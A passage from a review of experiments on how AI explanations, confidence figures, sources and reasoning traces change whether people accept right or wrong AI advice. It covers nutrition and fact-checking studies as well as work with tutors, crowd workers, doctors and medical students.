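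Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. In each meal, they had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour, choosing from about ten options. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested four replacements, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each. It was wrong on a quarter of the meals, always because it had missed the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. The explanation therefore contained a clue to every error, since a person who compared the list of ingredients with the photograph would see that something was missing.

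Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one version of this display also gave a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Others had to click a button, give their own answer, or wait 30 seconds before seeing the suggestion and explanation. These three forcing displays did not differ detectably, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing displays |
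|---|---|---|---|
| Took out the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Took out the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Took out the ingredient the AI wrongly suggested | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think first reduced overreliance by 16 points, yet accuracy over all meals hardly changed. The acceptance of right advice explains why. The AI was right on three quarters of the meals, so accuracy on those meals was approximately

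(56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 72% with the explanation at once

(57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 = 67% with the forcing displays

By this estimate, people got better at telling right advice from wrong, with discernment rising from about 8 points (72 − 64) to about 19 (67 − 48). But they also rejected more right advice, which was three times as common as wrong advice. The 19-point gain in accuracy when the AI was wrong added almost 5 points to overall accuracy, and the 5-point loss when it was right took away almost 4. If the AI had been right half the time, the same behaviour would have raised overall accuracy by 7 points.

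Even with forcing, people caught far fewer of the AI's errors than people who looked at the plate without AI. No group saw a suggestion without an explanation, so we cannot tell how much of the harm came from the explanation and how much from the suggestion.

Participants rated the forcing displays as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). Trust fell from 3.91 to 3.72, and the wish to use the system frequently from 3.78 to 3.62, but both changes could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between reducing overreliance and keeping users happy. The clearer evidence for this trade-off is that people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. This correlation does not establish that a display must be unpopular to reduce overreliance.

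Forcing detectably lowered ratings only among the half of participants who most enjoyed effortful thinking. Their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their wish to use the system from 3.75 to 3.44. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly benefits people who like to think hard, which could widen the gap between them and others. This difference in benefit appears mainly on a strict measure that required participants to take out the right ingredient and choose the best replacement despite wrong advice. Accuracy on it rose from 2% to 11% in the half who most enjoyed effortful thinking and from 3% to 6% in the other half. The share who took out the right ingredient, whatever they replaced it with, rose similarly in both halves, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. In the hard mazes, a liking for effortful thinking did not detectably change the benefit of the coloured route.

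### Evidence beside the AI's verdict

A designer can also show what the AI read instead of its argument. The fact-checking experiment *Show me the evidence* gave 208 crowd workers eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. A language model judged each claim true or false, and half its verdicts were wrong. Participants saw the verdict, the model's certainty as a percentage, and the two documents behind the verdict on one screen, with the documents in boxes they could click open.

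One group saw only a sentence restating the AI's verdict and its certainty. Another read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read an explanation of what had made the AI more or less certain. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI judged it false, with 31% certainty. The explanation of the verdict quoted the passage that the claim had distorted, which said that a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. Readers could find the passage in the original document. The explanation of the certainty listed matching phrases, such as "expended to" and "invested in building", and showed whether each match raised or lowered the AI's certainty. Some participants found explanations of certainty contradictory or hard to understand.

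| Display | Used right advice | Used wrong advice | Discernment (points) | Opened all documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 | 83% |
| With explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 | 57% |
| With explanation of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 | 55% |

People who saw an explanation opened fewer documents and did about as well as those who didn't. The experiment detected no effect of the explanations on which advice people used. People who saw the explanation of the verdict used both right and wrong advice slightly more often, as they would if they took it as a weak sign of the AI's competence, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

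People who saw a sentence that merely restated the verdict rated its usefulness 4.7 out of 7, compared with 5.1 for the explanation of the verdict, and reported using the restatement in 34% of their decisions. As with the empty explanations in the nutrition app, people can find a text useful even when it tells them nothing new.

Participants named the evidence as a basis for 68% of their decisions, more than any other source, and only three of the 208 never opened a document. In earlier studies where the evidence was behind links to other websites, people clicked on them far less often, in 10% to 28% of cases. Opening a box on the same screen takes less effort, which probably contributed to the difference, as the account based on checking would predict. But the tasks and instructions also differed, and participants in *Show me the evidence* had little else to do during the five minutes allowed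 for each claim.

The experiment does not show that evidence reduces overreliance, because it had no comparison group without the documents. In trial sessions, the researchers asked participants whether the claims were true, but participants read the documents and ignored the AI. The final version instead asked people to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. Someone who declined correct advice had therefore made a slower decision, not a wrong one, so team accuracy cannot be calculated from these choices.

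Participants who read the evidence still had to decide whether to trust it. The researchers withheld the names of the sources so that opinions of particular outlets would not affect the results, and told participants that the documents were reasonably reliable. Many still tried to guess where the texts came from. Some found a document more credible because it contained statistics, although statistics can be wrong.

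### Highlighted praise and written reasons

Highlighting shows people evidence without drawing them away from the case. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared it with written reasoning. After a short lesson, 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise had to, among other things, be specific (not just "Good job") and credit effort instead of talent.

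GPT-4 supplied the verdicts and explanations, and the researchers selected cases so that it was right 80% of the time. The highlighting coloured the parts of the tutor's message that GPT-4 identified as effective praise, and the written reasoning gave GPT-4's argument for its verdict. Every participant judged 20 messages with each of five displays, one of which had no AI. The table covers the four displays with AI, and its acceptance figures are calculated from the error rates that Chen and colleagues report.

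| Display | Tutors: right, wrong advice accepted | Tutors' discernment (points) | Lay people: right, wrong advice accepted | Lay people's discernment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 79.4%, 66.0% | 13.4 | 86.6%, 75.5% | 11.1 |
| Highlighting | 79.8%, 65.4% | 14.4 | 90.1%, 79.2% | 10.9 |
| Written reasoning | 84.4%, 75.0% | 9.4 | 88.5%, 79.7% | 8.8 |
| Both | 84.0%, 71.8% | 12.2 | 91.7%, 83.9% | 7.8 |

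Written reasoning made people accept more right advice and more wrong advice, and both effects were statistically detectable. People did not get better at telling right advice from wrong, so they were deferring more. Highlighting had no detectable effect on acceptance of right or wrong advice. At least in this task, prose that argues for an answer can evidently persuade people in a way that highlighting does not.

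Neither kind of explanation detectably changed accuracy, which stayed between 70% and 77% for both groups and all four displays, below the AI's 80%. For tutors, written reasoning raised acceptance of right advice by 5 percentage points and of wrong advice by 9. By the break-even rule, this raises accuracy only if the AI is right in more than 9 / (5 + 9) = 64% of cases. This AI was right in 80%, so tutors' accuracy rose slightly, from 70.3% to 72.6%, even though the reasoning did not help them recognise its errors.

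Both explanations also took time. People needed about 6 to 7 seconds per message with the verdict alone, 10 to 12 with written reasoning, and 11 to 13 with highlighting. Highlighting took as long as the written reasoning even though it added no text to read. People without any AI needed only about 7 seconds, so an explanation could have saved them little work. It could save more on the large mazes, because judging those without AI took a long search.

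The AI's mistakes were also on messages that people found difficult. Without AI, tutors judged 48% of these messages correctly and lay people 46%, no better than guessing. Someone who is unsure what counts as effective praise cannot use a highlighted phrase to find the AI's error. Highlights similarly failed to help with the difficult biographies in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Participants judging the praise messages also received only correct advice on the first five messages with each display, which the researchers arranged to keep them from losing confidence in the AI. This may have made them more trusting.

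Chen and colleagues interpret the difference between the groups as a paradox of expertise, because tutors overrode more right advice and ended up less accurate than lay people. But it is doubtful that the tutors were experts. Their average age was 22, and without AI they were right on 69.6% of messages, compared with 71.4% for lay people. Tutors accepted less of the AI's advice, both right and wrong, which lowers accuracy whenever the AI is better at the task than the person.

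### Choosing the explanation by the user's trust

If some people accept too much of an AI's advice and others too little, no single display can suit everyone, or even the same person all day. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) varied the explanation with the user's current trust in the AI. In series of 30 cases, lay people answered school science questions and doctors chose diagnoses for invented patients. For each case, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, answered again, and learned whether they and the AI had been right. Then they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

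The doctors' trust in the AI affected whether they accepted its diagnoses. In cases where a doctor's first answer differed from the AI's, the doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The adaptive system gave reasons for the AI's answer when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high.

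Srinivasan and Thomason report up to 38% less inappropriate reliance and up to 20% higher accuracy. These are the best results from several experiments with 30 lay people or 20 doctors per group, so typical gains are probably smaller. Forced pauses at moments of high trust also reduced overreliance, but pauses did not help people who trusted the AI too little.

The system selects an argument based on the reader's trust in the AI, regardless of whether the advice is right. A doctor with high trust would therefore see reasons against even a correct diagnosis. The method can still help on average, because it pushes people away from the mistake they are most likely to make at that moment. It also requires a measure of trust, which people in the experiments reported themselves. When the researchers tried to estimate trust from behaviour alone, their methods were not accurate enough to identify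 the moments of very high or low trust.

### When a reader can check a short display

Whether people can check a short display depends partly on the kind of statement it supports. One unbroken route proves that a maze has a way out. One reliable report of a windmill that generated as much energy as it took to build disproves the claim that windmills never do. In such cases, a designer can leave out everything else without weakening the proof.

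Other statements can be checked only against the whole record. If an AI tells a loan officer that an applicant paid late in March, one line of a bank statement is enough to confirm it. But if it says the applicant has never paid late, ten lines showing punctual payments prove very little. The officer would have to read every line, or trust that the AI searched them properly and did not leave out a late payment. A longer excerpt reduces the need for this trust, but only the full record removes it.

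A reader also needs to see how the evidence connects to the answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that highlighting words separately cannot show how they work together. In one fact-checking example, the name "Rodney" matters because it occurs in both the claim and the evidence. A line between the two occurrences would show the reader what to compare, whereas with highlights alone the reader has to find the match.

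In many decisions, the connection between the evidence and the conclusion is uncertain. A loan officer can check an applicant's payment history, but not the inference from that history to a future default. For that, the officer has to rely on personal experience or on the AI's track record with similar applicants.

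## Laboratory experiments: explanations written by language models

Chen and colleagues found that tutors and lay people accepted more advice, both right and wrong, when shown reasoning written by GPT-4. A language model can argue fluently for almost any answer, including a wrong one, so its prose may just make people agree more. But prose can also set out an argument in steps, which bars and coloured words can't do, and a reader may then notice a step that fails.

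### Neutral and persuasive explanations

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the tone of an explanation matters. Half of the 320 crowd workers predicted whether a student would pass a course, and half predicted whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Each judged 20 cases and learned after every answer whether it was right. GPT-4o supplied the AI predictions, which were right in roughly 67% to 69% of the student cases and 72% to 76% of the income cases.

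In each task, 40 people saw only the prediction, without a confidence score. Three other groups of 40 also read an explanation by GPT-4o, written in a different style for each group: neutral, persuasive, or "propaganda and logical fallacies". For one student, the neutral explanation cited good attendance and no failed classes, while the propaganda version called any doubt "a baseless attack on this student's evident potential". The text appeared word by word, and the answer buttons appeared only at the end.

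Accuracy did not detectably differ between the displays (p = 0.44), but reliance did. People who read neutral explanations followed the AI more often than people who saw only its prediction (p = 0.03). The paper shows the percentages only in a graph, but its test results imply a moderate gap of about 0.45 standard deviations. The increase with persuasive explanations just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the extreme style raised reliance less, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. Marusich and colleagues had predicted that reliance would increase with persuasiveness, but the neutral explanations had the clearest effect, so the rhetoric can't have caused it.

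In an exploratory analysis, the team compared reliance on right and wrong predictions. People followed right predictions more often with every display, but the explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, and in some cases more. People therefore seem to have been best at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw the prediction alone, although the team did not formally test this difference.

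The higher reliance may still have raised accuracy a little. If an AI is right 70% of the time and people accept 5 percentage points more of both its right and its wrong predictions, their accuracy rises by only 2 points. With 80 people per display judging 20 cases each, the margin of error is about 3 points, so a gain that small could easily have gone undetected.

### Longer explanations and confidence

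The three styles had similar word counts, so Marusich and colleagues' results provide little evidence about the effect of length. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) varied length in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In their experiments with multiple-choice and short-answer questions, people overestimated how often the AI was right when they read its default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident in the AI's answers, even when those answers were no more accurate.

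The team also compared people's confidence with the AI's internal confidence. The calibration gap is the difference between the two, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps narrowed when the explanations expressed doubt where the AI was unsure.

If people treat length as a sign of quality, cutting every explanation by half should lower their confidence in right and wrong answers alike. Wording that reflects how confident the AI is gives them a reason to doubt some answers more than others. However, these results concern people's confidence in the answers, and a person who feels less confident may still accept the advice.

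Dividing the text into smaller portions is another way to reduce how much people read at once. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested this on predictions of income and reoffending. People saw several analyses by a language model, either all together or one after another. Neither version significantly changed accuracy, overreliance or underreliance compared with no analysis. The researchers suspect that the random order of the analyses kept people from concentrating on the most important points.

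### Sources and contradictions

An explanation may help more if people can check it against other sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with answers from a fictional AI. Half the answers were wrong. Each participant saw right and wrong answers alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, and with both an explanation and links. The table gives the acceptance rates and the discernment and accuracy calculated from them.

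| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 | 51.5% |

Discernment is negative in the first two rows because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what participants already believed. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, and the difference between these effects was statistically significant (p = 0.002).

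Participants scored 4.8 points lower with sources alone than with explanations alone when the AI's answer was right, but 14.6 points higher when it was wrong. By the break-even rule, explanations alone would be the better choice for an AI that is right more than about 75% of the time.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly in 37.0% of cases where they clicked and 24.2% where they didn't. People who chose to click may have been more careful, so this difference doesn't show how much the sources themselves helped. The links were real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that bad links might have the opposite effect by making an answer look well supported.

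Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained facts that contradicted the answer. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil was "yes", but the explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half. People accepted 69.7% of the answers with these contradictions, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, which may differ from the rest in other ways too. Still, shortening the Brazil explanation by cutting the population figures would remove the evidence against the answer.

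### Displayed reasoning

Some language models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace can be very long, and designers can hide it, summarise it or show it in full. The steps it describes may differ from the computation that produced the answer.

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) compared these options in an experiment where 559 people answered ten LSAT-style reasoning questions. Participants could send the AI as many messages as they liked. The AI was right on five of the ten questions.

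| Display | Questions solved | Own estimate | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |
| Full trace | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |

The summary made people trust the AI more without improving their answers. This comparison is cleaner than the one with the full trace, because GPT-5 produced the answers for both groups. The full trace reduced the number of solved questions by 0.72, but its length may not be the cause, because a different model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote it and participants had to read it before they could see the answer. Fernandes and colleagues chose questions on which both models scored equally, but the models' styles and typical mistakes may still have differed.

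The paper does not separate acceptance of right and wrong advice. Copying every AI answer would have scored 5, and people with the full trace did only slightly better. In their comments, 35% described using the AI as their main source of answers, compared with 28% of people who saw summaries. About one in ten found the full trace a burden, and some asked the AI to shorten it.

People seem to prefer compact reasoning. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants rated summaries of a model's reasoning traces as easier to understand than the raw traces. But that study measured ratings, and higher ratings did not come with better answers in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment.

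A shorter argument can also make gaps harder to see. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) asked people to look for errors in step-by-step explanations and found that they seldom noticed when a necessary step was missing. The researchers suggest that readers may supply the missing step themselves, as people do in conversation. People who agreed with the AI's answer and trusted it more also found fewer errors, but this is only a correlation, and finding an error could itself reduce trust in the AI.

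### Turning SHAP values into prose

Designers can also use a language model to describe a SHAP chart in words. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Martens and colleagues (2025) in which people found such descriptions more convincing than the SHAP output in 93% of cases. The descriptions greatly improved people's understanding of the AI's reasoning but did not change how often they agreed with the AI.

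*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) also tested decisions, but its readers were language models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote short texts about 60 weekly forecasts of a household's electricity use. The same two models then judged how far each forecast was from the actual use, choosing from four ranges. They were right 41.7% of the time when they saw the SHAP values and the forecasting program's overall error, and 39.2% when they also had the text. The difference could easily be due to chance.

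Lukassen and colleagues report no gain in accuracy on any of their five tasks. On one task, the prose explanations made the language models reading them worse at spotting forecasts based on abnormal data. The researchers also conclude that the mere presence of prose inflates confidence, but in the forecasting-error task, adding prose to the SHAP values and error figures raised confidence only from 3.81 to 3.92 out of 5, which was not a detectable change. Language models may react to text differently from people, so these results are a reason to run the experiment with human readers but can't replace it.

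### A large gain on law-school questions

By contrast, Cohen, Feng and colleagues found in one of the three studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) that explanations written by a language model raised participants' accuracy on LSAT questions from 48.5% to 72.5%, well above the AI's own 60%.

Their first study showed the AI's answer before its explanation to separate the effects of the two. In it, 27 master's students completed visual puzzles by choosing the missing picture from eight options. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own, and then saw an explanation and could change their answer again. The explanation was either a written argument by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap showing which parts of the pictures, when covered up, most affected another AI's score.

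| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer raised students' accuracy by 12 points without changing their confidence. The explanation then made them more confident but no more accurate. If students had seen both at once, researchers might have attributed the whole gain to the explanation. Comparing each student with themselves also provides more information from a small group. But students had already committed to an answer twice before they saw the explanation, so the design may underestimate the effect of explanations that arrive together with the advice. With only 27 students, it could also miss a moderate effect.

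In the second study, 100 students worked on ten such puzzles, with 20 students assigned to each of five displays, one without AI and four with it. Students without AI were right 24.6% of the time, and those with AI 53.5% to 60.5%, with no detectable differences between the four AI displays. Students who read written explanations accepted 84.2% of the AI's right answers, but when the AI was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the correct one only 16.2% of the time. For students who saw the AI's probability for each option, the figures were 75.8% and 37.5%. The differences in how often students corrected the AI's wrong answers just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the groups did not all work on the same puzzles.

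The LSAT study had 80 students, again with 20 per display. They all answered the same ten questions with advice from ChatGPT-5, which answered six correctly. The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' earlier LSAT experiment.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Recovery from wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
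| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and model-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Accuracy is 0.6 times the second column plus 0.4 times the third. Of the 24 points gained over the answer alone, 16 came from accepting more right advice and 8 from recovering more often. Deference alone can't produce this result, because people who simply agree more recover from fewer errors. (Because the questions have four options, the table does not give exact discernment.)

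Each group had only 20 people, but the gain is large. If answers to different questions are independent, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the gain. The evidence on recovery is weaker because it rests on four questions, or 80 answers per group. Students with model-written explanations recovered in 38 of those 80 cases (47.5%), compared with 22 for students shown only the answer. One explanation with an obvious flaw could account for most of this difference. If all 20 students caught that error and did no better than the answer-only group on the other three questions, recovery would be 45.6%. The paper also prints identical test statistics for accuracy and recovery, which suggests a copying mistake in one of them.

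The comparison group also performed unusually poorly. Students who saw only ChatGPT-5's answer rejected more than a third of its correct advice, and would have scored 11.5 points higher if they had always copied its answer. By contrast, people who saw only the answer in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment scored 12 points higher than their AI.

### Whether checkable reasoning explains the gain

An LSAT question contains the statements from which its answer follows, so readers can check each step of an explanation against the text. But a table of facts about a student can't prove that he will pass a course. The difference between Cohen and colleagues' result and Marusich and colleagues' therefore fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations work when they let people verify the answer. The benefit of sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment fits it too, since an explanation alone gave people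 claims they couldn't check.

Checkable reasoning may be necessary for a gain like Cohen and colleagues', but it isn't enough. Other experiments with equally checkable questions found no gain. Answers to LSAT-style questions did not improve with reasoning summaries in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment or with expert arguments in Bansal and colleagues'. Words also helped less with the visual puzzles, whose answers follow from rules too. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because readers had to translate the words back into shapes.

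The content of the explanations may help account for the result. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on how each of the four options related to the argument. Even when the AI chose wrongly, readers would have had a description of the correct option to compare with the AI's choice. Fok and Weld similarly expected people to need a route to each exit in the three-exit maze. The contrastive explanations about exercise, however, left out the right answer whenever the AI was wrong. No group in the LSAT study saw only ChatGPT-5's reasons for its chosen answer, so this account remains untested.

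Payment may also have contributed. Cohen and colleagues paid students for each correct answer, which made checking worthwhile. Fernandes and colleagues promised people a bonus for correctly guessing their own score, so finding the AI's mistakes earned them nothing extra. The students' questions also had provable answers, unlike many of the questions that doctors and innovation screeners faced in other experiments with model-written explanations.

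### What a clean test of brevity would hold fixed

The explanation that worked best in the LSAT study was probably longer than the expert one, since it covered four options. That doesn't show that length helped, because experiments on prose usually change length, fluency and content together.

| Comparison | What differed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral and extreme explanations (Marusich and colleagues) | Tone and choice of arguments | Predictions and approximate length |
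| Full trace and summary (Fernandes and colleagues) | Length, style, the model used and when the answer appeared | Questions and the AI's score |
| Model-written and expert explanations (Cohen and colleagues) | Author, style and probably length and the options covered | Questions and the AI's answers |

A clean test would need at least three versions of each explanation. Suppose the full version, written by a language model, uses 120 words to give a loan officer four reasons for rejecting an applicant. The short version keeps only the two most important reasons, in the same sentences, and is 60 words long. The padded version adds 60 words of equally fluent but uninformative text to the short version. Comparing the short and padded versions shows the effect of length, and comparing the padded and full versions shows the effect of the two extra reasons.

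The AI's recommendation, its stated confidence, the tone, the layout, the timing of the explanation and the reward for a correct decision would all have to stay the same. A further group should see only the recommendation.

The test would also need some wrong recommendations whose mistake is visible in the two reasons that every version keeps, and others whose mistake is visible only in the reasons that the short version leaves out. Brevity could help officers find the first kind of mistake and hide the second, so an average over both might show no effect. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses part of this approach, planting known errors in displayed reasoning and asking participants to point to the faulty step, while controlling for the problem and the order of presentation.

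Such an experiment would have to be larger than the LSAT study. Researchers would need about 385 decisions on wrong advice for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 50% to 40%. If each participant sees four wrong recommendations, that means about 96 people per version, and more if some people are generally more trusting than others.

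## Experiments with doctors and other professionals

Most people who oversee an AI at work know the task better than a crowd worker does. A doctor who has seen many cases of shingles can reject a wrong diagnosis and notice when the reasons for it don't fit the patient. But experience can also make people less willing to take any advice, right or wrong, as with the tutors in Chen and colleagues' experiment on praise. Such people accept fewer of the AI's errors without being better at spotting them. The best way to test whether expertise protects against deference is therefore to compare how more and less experienced people respond to right and wrong advice on the same cases.

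### Early studies of prescribing

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists had rated each drug for each patient as 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers simulated the AI and made one in three of its recommendations wrong.

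Without a recommendation, the clinicians scored 0.357 on average. When they saw a wrong recommendation with an explanation listing four features of the patient's history, they scored 0.262. Wrong recommendations without an explanation already lowered the score to 0.298, so most of the loss came from the advice itself. The further drop of 0.036 could be due to chance. When the explanation said only that the recommendations used the patient's diagnostic codes, the score was 0.311.

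Correct recommendations hardly helped the clinicians, who scored 0.384 on average with them but would have scored 1 by following them. Clinicians who knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it. But clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning also tended to score lower, so they seem to have been more sceptical of the AI without being better judges of its advice.

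In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) studied a task with no agreed right answer. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Seeing the AI's suggested doses shifted doctors' fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour from their doses without advice. When a feature-importance explanation was added, the shift was 85 ml an hour, which was not detectably different. How closely doctors followed the AI had almost no relation to their years of experience or to how useful they rated the explanations. Some doctors commented that the features in the explanations made no physiological sense.

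In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues then moved the task to a simulation suite with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor and an experimenter playing the nurse. Nineteen doctors wore glasses that recorded where they looked. A screen showed a safe or unsafe dose recommendation with four kinds of explanation. The doctors looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, with 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) compared with 704 for safe advice. The researchers found no clear increase in attention to the explanations and concluded that these did not appear to "rescue" the doctors from bad advice.

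The data don't support so strong a conclusion. Average fixations on an explanation rose by a quarter, from 75 to 94, while fixations on the whole screen rose by just over a third. The team acknowledges that its sample was too small to detect a difference. Looking at an explanation also doesn't show whether the doctor used it to reject the advice.

### Medical students and the break-even point

In a larger experiment, *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues measured how explanations change the effect of right and wrong advice. They recruited 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth year at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student worked through 15 cases. For each case, they divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from GPT-4o, and divided the points again. The AI was right about 73% of the time.

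The payment rule encouraged honest answers. It gave 2 units for putting all the points on the right diagnosis, 1.2 for spreading them evenly and nothing for putting them all on a wrong one. Some students saw only the recommendation, while others also read which symptoms supported it, such as pain in the lower right of the abdomen and a raised white blood cell count. This was a focused explanation, but the experiment compared it only with no explanation, not with a fuller one.

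Accuracy here means the probability that students gave to the right diagnosis. According to the paper's abstract, explanations raised it by 4.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the AI was wrong. By the break-even rule, explanations are worth having if the AI is right in more than

4.6 / (4.3 + 4.6) = 52% of cases

Explanations therefore helped on average with this AI. The paper is a working draft and gives different figures elsewhere. Its main table reports a gain of 6.3 points and a loss of 4.9, for a break-even of 44%, and its text reports 6.0 and 4.4, for a break-even of 42%. All three break-even points are well below 73%.

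The probability that students gave the right diagnosis fell most among those who began with that diagnosis and then saw wrong advice. It was 79.9% before the advice. Afterwards it was 35.7% for students who saw no explanation and 21.3% for those who saw one. The wrong advice alone lowered it by 44 percentage points, and the explanation lowered it by another 14. The explanation helped students who began with a wrong diagnosis and saw right advice by almost as much. They gave the right diagnosis a probability of 88.4% with an explanation and 74.6% without one.

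To see whether students trusted the AI too much, Khanna and colleagues compared their answers with those of someone who knows the AI's accuracy and applies Bayes' rule. Let p be the probability that a student first gave to the diagnosis the AI went on to recommend, and μ the AI's accuracy. If the AI's errors fall evenly on the other four diagnoses, the new probability should be

pμ / (pμ + (1 − p)(1 − μ)/4)

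A student who has no idea which of the five diagnoses is correct gives each one 20%. If the AI is right 73% of the time, the student should then raise the recommended diagnosis to 73%. A student who raises it to 88% is behaving as if the AI were right 88% of the time. The researchers calculated the AI accuracy implied by each student's answers and averaged the results.

| | Implied accuracy, AI right | Implied accuracy, AI wrong |
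|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 83.9% | 75.8% |
| With explanation | 88.2% | 79.2% |

Students trusted the AI more when it was right, so they could partly tell good advice from bad. Explanations raised their trust by 4.3 points when the advice was right and by 3.4 points when it was wrong. Because these increases are so similar, the explanations seem mainly to have made students defer to the AI.

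### Whether abler students had more protection

Khanna and colleagues also sorted the students by how accurate their first answers were. Among the least accurate quarter, explanations added 5.2 points when the AI was right and cost 2.6 when it was wrong. Among the most accurate quarter, they added 4.2 and cost 10.0. The break-even accuracy is therefore 33% for the weakest students and 70% for the strongest, close to the AI's actual 73%. (The draft lists a net loss of 2.0 points for the strongest group, but weighting its own figures by the AI's accuracy gives a gain of 0.4.)

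Ability still gave students some protection against wrong advice. When the advice came with an explanation, the strongest quarter gave the right diagnosis a probability of 15.5%, compared with 9.2% for the weakest quarter without an explanation. But the strongest quarter would have given it 25.5% if they had seen only the recommendation. They had more correct judgements to lose, and a convincing argument for a wrong diagnosis led them to abandon some. The estimated drop of 10 points has a margin of error of about the same size, so the harm could be much smaller.

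The form of the recommendation mattered too. Half the students saw a single diagnosis, and the other half saw the AI's probabilities for several diagnoses. The last column weights the two results by the AI's 73% accuracy.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 89.0% | 10.4% | 67.8% |
| Single diagnosis with explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% | 71.8% |
| Probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% | 67.5% |
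| Probabilities with explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% | 70.1% |

Students resisted wrong advice best when they saw probabilities without an explanation. Adding an explanation removed most of the advantage that probabilities had over a single diagnosis. Khanna and colleagues suggest that the explanation turned an uncertain recommendation into a persuasive story. However, the harm from explanations was not detectably greater with probabilities (6.6 points) than with a single diagnosis (3.1 points).

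### Skin diagnosis by lay people and doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of explanation among people with and without medical training. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, but the figures here come from the December 2025 preprint.

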